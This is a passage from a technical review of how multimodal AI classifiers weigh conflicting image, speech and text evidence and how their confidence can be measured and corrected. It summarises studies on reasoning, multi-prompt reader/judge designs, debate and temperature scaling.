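All four models were most accurate with text, but when sources conflicted, Baichuan most often followed the image and Qwen most often followed the speech. A model therefore doesn't always follow the source it handles most accurately.

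"Contradictory" is a slightly misleading name for this condition, because Erin can be both blue and friendly. All three supported answers follow from the facts, so a well-calibrated model would give each a probability of about one third. In the sample response that Wang and colleagues print, Qwen's written reasoning includes two of the options that follow, then settles on one because the question asks for a single answer. The final letter alone doesn't show that the model had found a second supported answer.

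Wang and colleagues measured how much mixing modalities hurts performance, using cases with one deciding fact and several irrelevant ones. They either put all the facts in one modality or spread them over three.

| Modality of the deciding fact | All facts in that modality (%) | Irrelevant facts in the other two (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 65.3 | 62.5 |
| Speech | 74.7 | 68.2 |
| Text | 94.5 | 80.2 |
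| Average | 78.2 | 70.3 |

They emphasise the fall from 94.5% with text alone to 70.3% with mixed evidence. That comparison exaggerates the effect of mixing, because in two thirds of the mixed cases the deciding fact was in a modality the models handled less well than text. Mixing lowered the score by 8 points on average, and by 14 when the deciding fact was in text.

Accuracy fell more when the answer required one fact from each modality. It averaged 52.0%, compared with 73.2% when all three facts were in the diagram, the weakest modality. Even repeating the same fact in all three modalities, which adds no evidence, lowered average accuracy from 96.4% with text alone to 90.7%.

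The models were nearly perfect when they only had to identify the facts present. Wang and colleagues therefore gave three of the models two prompts, one after the other, on the cases with irrelevant facts. The first prompt asked for a list of all the facts in the image, audio and text. The second added the rules and the question, with the original evidence and the list still in the conversation. Accuracy rose substantially in all three models, although the gains are shown only in a chart.

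They conclude that the models struggle to recognise facts and reason about them in the same step. Another possible explanation is that the list turned every fact into text, the form the models handled best. Either explanation would justify trying a list.

But the list can introduce a new error. In the printed example, Qwen found all three facts but attributed each to the wrong modality. This did no harm because the facts didn't conflict. In the insurance claim, Qwen could attribute the front damage to the driver and the rear damage to the photograph, and any warning about the driver's reliability would then count against the wrong evidence. A tester should check the source listed for each fact as well as the fact itself.

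Wang and colleagues also found that the early layers weight the modalities unevenly. A simple classifier trained on the models' attention could identify the modality of every fact, and in Qwen the first four layers were the most informative. This shows that the models handle the modalities differently, but not that they weight them badly. For stronger evidence, the researchers changed the temperature, a number that divides the attention scores before they are converted to weights. Raising it from 1 to 1.8 makes attention more even, so a split of 0.80 to 0.20 becomes 0.68 to 0.32. Higher temperatures in the first four layers improved accuracy significantly, while changes in later layers had little effect. But a higher temperature also evens out attention among tokens within each modality, so the gain may not come entirely from a better balance between modalities.

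These results concern accuracy. The study did not record the models' confidence, so a model that failed to combine its evidence may have been appropriately unsure of its answer.

### How written reasoning changes the token probability

When a model reasons in writing, the probability of its final answer depends on the evidence and on everything it has written so far. If *r* is one possible chain of reasoning, then

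P(answer | evidence) = Σ P(*r* | evidence) × P(answer | evidence, *r*),

where the sum runs over all the chains the model might write. The token probability in a single response is only the last factor, for the one chain that the model happened to write.

Suppose a model's reasoning about the insurance claim concludes "rear" in 60% of responses and "front" in 40%, and the model then gives the matching label with a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of "rear" is about 0.60, but within each response the label that matches the reasoning has a probability of 0.99. The uncertainty is in which reasoning the model writes, so sampling several responses can reveal it.

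Welch and colleagues tested this on four sets of questions about images, with and without written reasoning. Their main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, describes how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. For the self-check, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and took the probability of "yes" as its confidence. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning, then with it.

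| Questions | Accuracy (%) | Token probability | Self-check | Agreement among ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 79.3 → 76.2 | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.71 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.26 |
| General knowledge | 55.9 → 52.1 | 0.53 → 0.24 | 0.47 → 0.44 | 0.44 → 0.48 |
| University subjects | 38.1 → 46.0 | 0.45 → 0.12 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.11 → 0.43 |
| Mathematics | 63.6 → 70.4 | 0.43 → 0.22 | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.35 → 0.68 |

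Reasoning made token probability a worse guide to correctness on all four sets, even where it made answers more accurate. It made agreement a better guide on three sets but only half as good on pet breeds, where it also lowered accuracy slightly.

Calibration followed a similar pattern. Across four models and four datasets, reasoning raised the expected calibration error for the token probability in 13 of 16 combinations. It lowered the error for agreement in all 16 and for the self-check in 10. With InternVL3-9B on the mathematics questions, the error for the token probability rose from 0.047 to 0.200, although accuracy fell by only about one point. Agreement was still imperfect, with errors of 0.08 to 0.54 when the models reasoned.

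To find out why the token probability got worse, Welch and colleagues hid every mention of the final answer in the written reasoning and recalculated the probability of that answer. On 3,900 general-knowledge questions, this raised the ranking score from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 measured without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Repeating the answer in the reasoning therefore accounts for most of the drop on these questions. On mathematics, hiding the answer raised the score only from 0.12 to 0.20, perhaps because a calculation can make its result predictable without stating it.

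Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so the length of the reasoning does not explain the inflation. On the mathematics questions, the probability of the eventual answer rose as the model wrote, at almost the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. When Welch and colleagues asked a model to reason and answer again in the same conversation, the answer's probability came close to 1 after one repetition. A tester who wants an independent second answer has to start a new conversation.

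None of these questions included evidence that conflicted across modalities. But the mechanism requires only a written conclusion, so it should also operate when a model has resolved such a conflict in its reasoning.

### False statements and conflicting looks

The image stays available while a model reasons, so the model could catch a mistake by checking the image. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested whether models do this. They placed one false sentence about the image, such as the wrong colour for a wall, at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. The test covered 3,000 items and ten open models. For each model, they counted only the items it answered correctly both without an added sentence and with a true one.

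As a control, they used a neutral sentence about examining the image. They also replaced the image with text stating the same fact. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Items | Neutral sentence, image (%) | False sentence, image (%) | False sentence, text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94 | 50 | 86 |
| Charts | 96 | 69 | 79 |
| Mathematics problems | 94 | 78 | 87 |

With photographs, the models gave the answer implied by the false sentence 46% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 84% for Gemma-4-26B to 16% for ERNIE-4.5-VL. Even on photograph questions that a model had initially answered with a probability above 0.99, it recovered from the false sentence only 47.5% of the time.

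In a smaller set of photograph questions, moving the false sentence from the model's reasoning to the user's prompt raised Kimi-VL's recovery rate from 17% to 64% but lowered Gemma's from 84% to 37%. A model that resists a driver's false statement may therefore still follow its own misreading of the photograph, so a tester needs to check both.

The models' attention doesn't explain these failures. Models that adopted the false sentence paid at least 74% as much attention to the image as those that recovered. In two models, strengthening attention to the image changed recovery by between −2.7 and +4.7 points. *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* did find gains from rebalancing attention, but it measured whether models recognised a conflict between two items in the prompt, while Lyu and colleagues measured whether a model overruled a sentence in its own reasoning. More attention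 to the image may help a model recognise a conflict without helping it overrule its own reasoning.

In a sample of responses, more than half of the recoveries never mentioned the false sentence. Failing to mention a conflict is therefore weak evidence that the model missed it.

In those tests, the experimenters wrote the mistakes. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?*, studied contradictions that models produce themselves. In one example, a model wrote that a beach sign pointed left, then looked again and wrote that all the signs pointed right. Across four models and four benchmarks, 42% of responses contained conflicting statements about the image. This count excludes cases where the model openly corrected itself or only considered a possibility.

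Looking again did not make the statements more accurate. Between looks, 4.2% of them changed from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right. Yet the answer usually agreed with the later statement. When a wrong statement came after a right one, 69% of answers agreed with the wrong one and 25% with the right one.

The later statement might simply reflect an answer the model already preferred. To isolate the effect of order, Ma and colleagues copied one right and one wrong statement from each response, added both to the end of the reasoning in either order, and let the model answer.

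| Last statement | Accuracy without a hint (%) | Accuracy with a hint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 20.9 | 66.6 |
| Right | 82.8 | 81.8 |

The hint identified the object and property on which the statements disagreed, but not which statement was right. It greatly reduced the effect of statement order and barely affected the cases that ended with the right statement. The models could evidently resolve many of these conflicts but had not done so without the hint.

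Conflicting statements are also a useful warning sign. In each of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy was 11 to 25 points lower on responses that contained them than on the others. Harder questions may explain some of that difference. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Lyu and colleagues measured the confidence of the final answers, so it is unknown whether confidence was also lower on these responses.

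### Why reasoning can also improve calibration

Some work on text-only questions points the other way. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six models trained to reason at length with versions without that training. Each model reasoned about the question and about its own confidence, then chose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons.

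Higher accuracy doesn't explain this. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, R1-Distill-Qwen was right 73% of the time and Qwen2.5-Instruct 72%, but their calibration errors were 0.042 and 0.129. On another question set, GLM-Z1 had a lower calibration error than GLM-4 although it was 7 points less accurate. Yoon and colleagues attribute the better calibration to the habit of considering alternatives and backtracking. Calibration improved as the reasoning progressed, and it got worse when the researchers removed these steps.

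The studies largely measure different things. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a model will answer correctly given only the question,

P(correct | question),

from the probability that a particular answer is correct once the reasoning and answer are known,

P(correct | question, reasoning, answer).

A confidence stated at the end is meant to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The token probability, P(answer | question, reasoning), measures how predictable the answer is, not whether it is correct. If the reasoning mentions a serious doubt and then settles on "rear", the stated confidence can reflect the doubt while the token probability of "rear" stays close to 1. The self-check's mixed results in Welch and colleagues' tests fit this explanation, since a self-check can also take doubts into account but doesn't always do so.

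A model can also be better calibrated than its counterpart and still be overconfident. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models are generally overconfident and become more so with deeper reasoning, especially when accuracy does not also rise. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) links larger reasoning budgets to inflated stated confidence in small models answering questions designed to mislead. These increases are harder to reconcile with the finding that calibration improves during reasoning. The type of question may matter, because exploring alternatives helps only if the model can find and recognise a better answer.

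Images may make that harder. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, models corrected a false statement about a photograph far less often when the evidence was the image than when it was text. If a model rarely corrects what it has written about an image, further reasoning may make it more confident without giving it more evidence. In Yang and colleagues' recheck test, a vision-language model's stated confidence barely changed after it wrote that it would look again, which is consistent with this. But no study has compared how well calibrated stated confidence is on the same questions when the evidence is text and when it is an image, with and without reasoning.

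### From one pass to high confidence

Experiments directly support several links between a single pass and a wrong verdict. Models miss contradictions between modalities that they would detect within one, and rebalancing their attention reduces the problem. Mixing modalities lowers accuracy even when the facts don't conflict. When a model's own statements about an image disagree, the order of those statements can determine its answer.

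Only written reasoning has direct evidence linking it to high confidence. It inflates token probabilities on ordinary image questions, but its effect on conflicting evidence is inferred. It also can't explain every failure, because Li and colleagues' decision models followed false claims without writing any reasoning. Even when those models' answers stayed the same, the various prompt changes moved their answer probabilities by an average of 3 to 9 points. These averages ignore direction, so they don't show overconfidence.

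The claim that an unnoticed conflict causes high confidence is also an inference. *When Audio and Text Disagree* found high token probabilities when a description contradicted a recording, but did not establish whether confidence was higher when the model missed the contradiction. Training that rewards decisive answers could produce the same confidence even in a model that noticed the contradiction.

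A tester could separate these explanations by preparing two versions of each case in a conflict set, one with a hint like Ma and colleagues' and one with a control sentence of the same length that doesn't mention a conflict. If missing the conflict causes the overconfidence, the hint should narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy more than the control sentence does. If the response mentions the conflict and the model is still just as overconfident, the problem is in how it turns the evidence into a number. The tester should measure confidence by agreement among fresh responses as well as by token probability, because the hint also gives the model more to write about, and that alone could raise the token probability.

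## Splitting the evidence among several prompts

If a classifier makes mistakes because it has to read, compare and decide in one pass, an obvious remedy is to give those jobs to separate prompts. In the usual design, each modality has its own prompt, called a reader, and another prompt, called the judge, combines the readers' reports.

### Readers and a judge

For the insurance claim, one reader receives the photograph, another the driver's statement and a third the recorded phone call. Each answers the same question and returns a label, a confidence, the evidence for both and any doubts. Suppose their reports match the earlier single-modality runs: "front" at 0.80 from the photograph, "rear" at 0.95 from the statement and "rear" at 0.60 from the call.

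The judge can be a fixed rule or another model. Fixed rules all choose "rear" here, but with very different confidence.

| Rule | Confidence in "rear" |
|---|---|
| Follow the most confident reader | 0.95 |
| Add the log-odds, assuming even prior odds and independent reports | 0.88 |
| Add the log-odds, but ignore the call as a repeat of the statement | 0.83 |
| Average the three probabilities | 0.58 |

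All four rules take the readers' confidences at face value, so a reader's overconfidence carries over into the result. Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026), in *CSC*, guard against this in a bot detector made of trained classifiers. They first correct each classifier's score *p* to

*q* = σ(*a* × logit(*p*) + *b*),

where logit(*p*) is the log-odds of *p*, σ converts log-odds back to a probability, and labelled accounts determine *a* and *b*. The detector then takes a weighted average of the corrected scores, including one from a further classifier trained on the disagreement between modalities. A tester could correct the readers' confidences in the same way. But an average is never more confident than its most confident input, so it undervalues independent sources that agree. Two such sources at 0.8 justify 0.94.

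A model can use the content of the reports as well as the numbers. It might detect that the call only repeats the statement, which no rule in the table can do by itself. However, the model's confidence then needs testing, as any other classifier's does.

The designer also has to decide what the judge sees. In MAG-Bot, the bot-detection system from the opening example, the judge receives only the reports, because Zhao and Qi wanted to prevent it from repeating the single-prompt audit. As a result, it cannot catch a misread photograph. Giving the judge the photograph as well would let it check for misreadings, but would again combine reading and deciding in one prompt.

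Agreement among readers is more informative when they work in isolation, because none can copy another. But isolated readers are not necessarily independent. In MAG-Bot, for example, the language and context readers both receive recent tweets, and all the readers may share the underlying model's blind spots.

### MAG-Bot on 585 accounts

Zhao and Qi compared MAG-Bot with a single prompt on 585 test accounts, 421 of them bots. In the table below, precision is the share of "bot" verdicts that were right, recall is the share of bots found, and F1 combines the two. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, bots labelled correctly and humans labelled correctly. The first row and the last column are recalculated from the published figures.

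| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "bot" | 0.720 | 0.720 | 1.000 | 0.837 | 0.50 |
| Single prompt | 0.585 | 0.773 | 0.599 | 0.675 | 0.57 |
| MAG-Bot | 0.702 | 0.779 | 0.829 | 0.803 | 0.60–0.61 |
| Trained classifier (XGBoost) | 0.733 | 0.742 | 0.964 | 0.839 | 0.55 |
| Trained classifier (logistic regression) | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.991 | 0.839 | 0.52 |

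MAG-Bot scored 12 points higher than the single prompt on accuracy and 23 points higher on recall. But always answering "bot" would have scored higher than MAG-Bot on both accuracy and F1. The published comparison doesn't show this because its simplest baseline always answers "human", the more common label in the training data, and scores only 0.280.

MAG-Bot's balanced accuracy was 3 or 4 points higher than the single prompt's (its published figures are not exactly consistent). With only 164 human accounts in the test, that difference could be chance. MAG-Bot labelled 38–40% of the humans correctly, compared with 55% for the single prompt.

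The improvement came partly from better recall and partly from a shift towards more "bot" verdicts, although Zhao and Qi describe it as better recall rather than a simple shift. MAG-Bot labelled about 120 more accounts as bots than the single prompt did. Changing 120 of the single prompt's "human" verdicts to "bot" at random would have raised accuracy to about 0.65, which is more than half of the gain. It would also have lowered balanced accuracy to 0.54, so MAG-Bot's extra "bot" verdicts were better than chance.

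The better system depends on how common bots are. If one account in ten were a bot and the error rates stayed the same, the single prompt would be 55% accurate and MAG-Bot about 43%. The same recalculation changes the ranking of the trained classifiers, which Zhao and Qi call the strongest methods. These classifiers labelled 94% and 98% of all accounts "bot", and their balanced accuracy is lower than that of both language-model systems.

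It is also unclear how much of the gain came from splitting the evidence, because Zhao and Qi attribute it mainly to the rewritten instructions for two of the readers. Wording evidently matters a great deal, since four versions of the single prompt had accuracies from 0.35 to 0.60 on the same 20 accounts.

In earlier tests on 100 accounts, a majority vote, a vote weighted by confidence and a rule that favoured "bot" all did worse than the model judge. On the full test, MAG-Bot used 2.7 times as many tokens as the single prompt and took about twice as long. There are no calibration figures, so the lower confidence on the academic account is only a single example.

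### Four specialists and a consistency check

*Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (Martinez, 2026) is a text-only study that does measure confidence. It gave multiple-choice medical questions to four specialists, all the same small model with different instructions. Each specialist read the whole question, so the study divided the roles but not the evidence. Most of the questions were ones on which the specialists had disagreed in a preliminary run.

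The study also tested a consistency check. After answering, the specialist writes four factual questions based on its reasoning. It answers each one twice, once with the reasoning visible and once without, and the software compares the wording of the two answers. The specialist's confidence is then multiplied by the share of pairs that match, so 0.90 becomes 0.45 if two of the four pairs differ. The results on 250 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam were as follows.

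| System | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 54.4 | 0.899 | 0.355 | 0.574 |
| One specialist with check | 54.4 | 0.424 | 0.178 | 0.556 |
| Four specialists | 57.2 | 0.905 | 0.336 | 0.587 |
| Four specialists with check | 59.2 | 0.569 | 0.091 | 0.630 |

Adding three specialists left the confidence at about 0.90, even though the questions were chosen for disagreement. Part of the reason is the formula for combining them. When the specialists disagree, the confidence in the winning answer is

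*v* × (mean confidence of its supporters) + (1 − *v*) × (lowest confidence among its supporters),

where *v* is the share of specialists who chose it. Suppose two specialists choose B at 0.90 and the others choose A and C at 0.85. The mean and the minimum are both 0.90, so the system reports 0.90 for an answer that half the panel rejected. Dividing B's total by everyone's total would give 0.51. The study therefore shows that having several opinions does not lower confidence if the judge ignores dissent. It does not show what a judge that took dissent into account would have done.

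The check improved calibration considerably, but it tends to lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike. With one specialist, it pushed mean confidence 12 points below accuracy, and it made confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones on three of the four question sets. Comparing answers by their wording can also penalise a harmless paraphrase. Martinez points out the opposite weakness, that a specialist can be consistent and wrong. On 250 questions from Indian entrance exams, which depend more on recalling facts, the full system was still overconfident by 11 points.

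The table makes the accuracy gain look more certain than it is. Its single-specialist score is for the lung specialist only. The four specialists averaged 57.2% when working alone, the same as the panel without the check. The full system also used about 16 times as many model calls as one specialist. Martinez did not compare it with sampling one prompt that many times, so the extra computation might account for some of the benefit.

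### Describing the image before reading the text

A system can protect just one modality from the influence of the others, rather than use a separate reader for each. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) had a model describe an image in answer to a question, without showing it the accompanying text. A second prompt then gave the same model the description, the text and the question, but not the image.

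The main test used 499 pictures of odd scenes, each paired with a false sentence describing a more ordinary scene, and compared four procedures. In the third, the model already had the text when it described the image, which separates the effect of withholding the text from the effect of using two steps.

| Model | One prompt (%) | Description alone (%) | Two steps, text visible throughout (%) | Two steps, text withheld at first (%) |
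|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9 | 49.7 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.7 | 54.9 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7 | 35.9 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3 | 39.7 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3 | 32.5 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8 | 48.3 | 64.5 | 68.0 |

Withholding the text raised GPT-5.1's score by 20 points and four other models' scores by 3 to 8 points, but lowered Kimi-K2.5's by 5 points. Every model except Qwen3-Instruct achieved most of its improvement over one prompt even when the text was visible throughout. Qwen3-Instruct did best with everything in one prompt.

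Much of the gain may not require a second prompt. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5% when a single prompt had it list the visual and textual evidence separately before answering. *Compose and Fuse* reports a similar benefit from listing facts first, though it used a separate prompt to produce the list.

These scores also depend on an unusual kind of question, which asks what is typical but has a correct answer determined by the image. One asks what utensil people typically use to eat soup, and the correct answer is "fork" because the picture shows a fork. A model that answers "spoon" may still have recognised the fork. The second prompt's instructions favour the description when it is confident and contradicts the text, so it is clearer which answer counts as correct. This could explain why the two-step procedure also helped when the text was true and did not conflict with the image, raising GPT-5.1's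 score from 17.8% to 79.4%.

A preference for the description could do no harm in this test because the image was always right, but it could in an insurance file that contains a photograph of the wrong car. The results also depended on the source of the text. When GPT-4o rewrote the false sentences for 100 of the pictures, a single prompt beat the two-step procedure for three of the four models tested.

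The study measured accuracy but not calibration, though its results suggest that a reader's stated confidence may be of little use to a judge. In a simulation with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system used the two-step answer when the description's confidence was above a cut-off and the one-prompt answer otherwise. Moving the cut-off anywhere between 0 and 0.85 barely changed accuracy, because the confidences clustered near the top of the scale.

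### When the reports conflict

Two medical systems have explicit procedures for conflicting reports. *PathoSage* (2026) answers questions about microscope images with the help of specialised tools, which may for example count cells or classify tissue. For each category of tool, a separate prompt looks at the image and the tool's output, then records whether it agrees with the output and how relevant the output is. Software computes a weight for each tool:

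weight = relevance × agreement × past reliability.

It also writes a report on any conflicts. A final prompt receives this report, the tools' findings and the image, but not the earlier conversation.

Giving GPT-5.4 the tools and textbook passages in a shared context raised its accuracy from 72.9% to 75.8%. The conflict procedure added about 2 points, bringing accuracy to 77.6%, and records of past performance raised it to 79.6%. The study did not measure confidence. The same model judges the tools against the image and then sees the image again in the final prompt, so a misreading of the image can count twice.

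The formula for updating reliability also penalizes the wrong tools. When the final answer is wrong, the formula lowers a tool's reliability score more the more the model disagreed with that tool. It therefore penalizes a tool that was right but overruled, and not one that helped mislead the model. Comparing each tool's output with the true label would avoid this.

*DepressionAgent* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assesses depression risk from video blogs. Separate components describe the transcript, the voice and the picture without judging risk. One branch then assesses the transcript, and another assesses the voice and picture together. Within each branch, one prompt argues for a risk of depression, a second looks for counter-evidence and a third decides. If the branches disagree, the system identifies the reason and sends the case back to them.

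On 885 videos, this reconsideration corrected 111 wrong verdicts and spoiled 59 right ones, raising accuracy from 83.7% to 89.6%. More than a third of the changes that affected accuracy were therefore for the worse. The transcript alone also scored 89.6%, so resolving the conflicts only brought the system level with its best modality. A final step, which reread the transcript whenever the verdict was "low risk", raised accuracy to 92.4%. If the text-only version lacked that step, the system's advantage over it may have come from rereading the transcript and not from the voice or picture.

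Zhu and colleagues also provide the comparison with a single prompt that most favours splitting. On the same videos and with the same underlying model, the full system was more accurate than one prompt by 20 points with Qwen3-Omni, 29 points with GPT-5.5 and 21 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These gains are large, but splitting may not explain all of them, because the full system also had more detailed instructions and made many more calls. Splitting does not reliably help in emotion recognition. In the study of modality sabotage, a vote among separate readers raised accuracy on one dataset and lowered it on another.

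### Debate

In a debate, the participants read one another's arguments and answer again, usually for several rounds. Debate is a different remedy from splitting the evidence, and its results are mostly discouraging.

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 policy debates among ten models. The models privately estimated their chance of winning after each of three speeches. The average estimate rose from 72.9% to 83.3%, although at most one side can win. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished by giving themselves at least a 75% chance. Even when each model debated a copy of itself and was told that its chance was exactly 50%, the average rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. These results suggest that a reader told to argue for "rear" should not also supply the confidence in "rear", although the figures measure confidence in winning with an assigned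 side rather than confidence in a label.

Debaters who have to agree on an answer can settle on one too early. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared discussions that ended with a wrong answer to those that ended with a right one. Reasoning errors were equally common in both, but the failed discussions more often had early agreement (71% vs. 20%) and an uncorrected wrong framing (60% vs. 8%).

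Agreement after a debate is a poor substitute for agreement among independent samples. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a small model exchange answers on hard mathematics and science questions. Agreement within a team reached up to 90%, but accuracy was no better than when each copy revised its answer alone. In the worst case, at least one copy had the right answer but the team voted for a wrong one on 32% of questions. Debating also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone.

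Debate adds little information when the debaters share a model and all the evidence. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judge whether a source supported a claim. The copies acted as a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert. Their second-round arguments were usually very close in content to their first-round arguments. The advocate and the expert tended to be wrong on the same cases, with error correlations of 0.67 to 0.93 across six datasets. The sceptic's errors overlapped less with theirs on some datasets, but a fixed rule let the other two agents outvote it.

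Confidence scores were almost uninformative. Verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or above were right about 58% of the time, compared with about 63% for those between 0.6 and 0.7. The panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above to 4.4 points below that of a single judge, GPT-5 mini. Because the single judge was a different model, the effect of the debate itself is unknown. With another reference model, the largest gain became a small loss.

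Giving agents new evidence seems to help more than adding agents. Pitre and colleagues found that letting agents search for documents cut failures on two question sets from 74.6% to 36.4%, while enlarging the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) instead trains agents to state calibrated confidence and to use the confidence that other agents state. This could reduce the influence of a confident but unreliable agent, but it cannot supply evidence that no agent has.

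### What splitting costs

Splitting can lose evidence that appears only when the modalities are considered together. In the earlier sarcasm example, where text and face together justified 0.95, a judge that combines two separate probabilities of sarcasm can only return 0.50. If the reports describe the tone of the text and the expression on the face, a model judge can still notice the mismatch. But each reader has to mention the right details without knowing what the other modality shows, so a smile that comes just too late after a particular word will probably not appear in either report.

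Splitting can also produce several reports that rely on the same piece of evidence, which the judge may then count more than once. Each report should therefore quote the evidence it relies on, so that the judge can recognise repeats.

The extra computation could instead be used to run the single prompt repeatedly. Zhao and Qi's token budget would allow two or three runs, and Martinez's 16 calls would give a fairly good estimate of how often the answer changes.

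### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A fair test would give every version the same model, evidence, answer options and guidance on weighing weak signs. Each version would also get the same number of labelled cases for revising its prompts and correcting its confidence. The versions could then differ as follows.

| Version | Difference from the version above |
|---|---|
| One prompt, run several times | – |
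| One prompt that lists what each item shows before the verdict, run several times | The list |
| Separate readers, with a judge that sees their reports and all the evidence | Reading in isolation |
| Separate readers, with a judge that sees only their reports | Evidence withheld from the judge |

The tester should run the first two versions enough times to match the token use of the readers and judge. The test set should contain equal numbers of each label, or the tester should report the error rate for each label, so that a general shift towards "bot" is not mistaken for better judgement.

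The main result is the overconfidence gap, measured on the conflict set and on matched cases in which the modalities agree. A design that lowers confidence on every case will narrow the gap on the conflict set but make the classifier underconfident on the matched cases. Splitting has helped with conflict only if the gap narrows on the conflict set while confidence on the matched cases stays accurate. None of the studies of separate readers has made this comparison.

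## Correcting the confidence of a single prompt

A tester can also keep the single prompt and correct the confidence it returns. Some corrections need only the classifier's outputs and a set of labelled cases. Others need the raw scores behind each token, or a model whose weights the tester can change.

### One correction for every case

The standard method is temperature scaling, which *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) traces to work by Guo and colleagues in 2017. It divides a model's raw scores by a number *T* before software converts them to probabilities. For a verdict between two labels, this amounts to dividing the log-odds of the confidence *c*:

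corrected confidence = σ(logit(*c*) / *T*).

The tester tries different values of *T* on labelled cases and keeps the one that gives the true outcomes the highest probability. At *T* = 2, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.75.

A single temperature can't properly correct two kinds of case that need different corrections. In the earlier hypothetical set of 800 agreeing and 200 conflicting cases, the best single temperature is about 1.4.

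| | 800 agreeing | 200 conflicting | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.846 |
| Original confidence | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.924 |
| Confidence after one temperature | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.854 |

The overall gap shrinks from 0.078 to 0.008, which makes the classifier look almost perfectly calibrated, but the gap on the conflict set is still 0.28 and the agreeing cases have become underconfident. A more flexible formula could fit these numbers, but only because the two kinds of case happen to have different confidences. If both had a confidence of 0.92, any formula that used only confidence would correct them equally.

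There is good evidence that temperature scaling works on ordinary questions. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found that a single fitted temperature consistently improved calibration on question-answering tasks, and did better than more complex token-level corrections. It also improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Applying a temperature to a finished confidence can't improve that ranking, because it leaves the order of the cases unchanged.

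Confidence is harder to correct in disputed cases. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) compared the standard temperature, fitted to one label per case, with the temperature that best matched the spread of labels from many people. The second temperature was about 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for pairs of sentences and about 1.3 times as high for images, on which people disagreed less. The conflict was between people's labels rather than between modalities, but the standard temperature was again too low for uncertain cases.

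Stated confidence can also be too uniform for any temperature to help. In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026), MedGemma labelled images of colorectal tissue with stated confidences clustered between 0.9 and 1.0, but it was right only about 40% of the time. Temperature scaling lowered its calibration error from 0.553 to 0.106, but the fitted temperature was 200, the highest value the search allowed. The error fell because this temperature moved nearly every confidence to about 0.5, which is about 10 points from the accuracy. The corrected confidences are no more useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. Ferdous reports a similar negative result for damaged photographs.

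### Adding a conflict flag

A correction can treat conflicting cases differently if it receives a flag *f*, which is 1 when the modalities appear to conflict and 0 otherwise. The formula that Qian and colleagues used to correct each classifier's score then gains one term:

corrected confidence = σ(*a* × logit(*c*) + *b* + *d* × *f*).

With *a* = 1, *b* = −0.14 and *d* = −1.85, the corrected confidence is 0.92 for the agreeing cases and 0.55 for the conflicting ones, which matches the accuracy in each group.

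A real flag makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 80% of the conflicts but also marks 10% of the agreeing cases, and neither rate depends on whether the verdict is right. The 240 flagged cases have an accuracy of 0.67 and the other 760 an accuracy of 0.90. If each case's confidence is set to its group's accuracy, mean confidence on the true conflicts is 0.72. Overconfidence on the conflicts falls to 0.17, about half its original size, while the agreeing cases become underconfident by 0.04. The group accuracies also depend on how common conflicts are, so the tester has to refit the correction if that changes.

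The flag must come from something available when the model is in use, such as disagreement between single-modality runs or a separate question about whether the sources agree. Pan and colleagues compare a model's raw scores from the image alone with those from the text alone, and use 200 labelled samples to set the threshold for a conflict. All of these options need extra runs. The worked example is only an illustration, since none of the studies discussed here tested a flagged correction on conflicting cases.

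### Combining two confidence signals

If the model service supplies token probabilities, a tester can combine them with stated confidence. *Instinct vs. Reflection* does this for multiple-choice questions about images, using one response per question. It measures how well the two confidences agree:

agreement = exp(−(token probability − stated confidence)² / τ),

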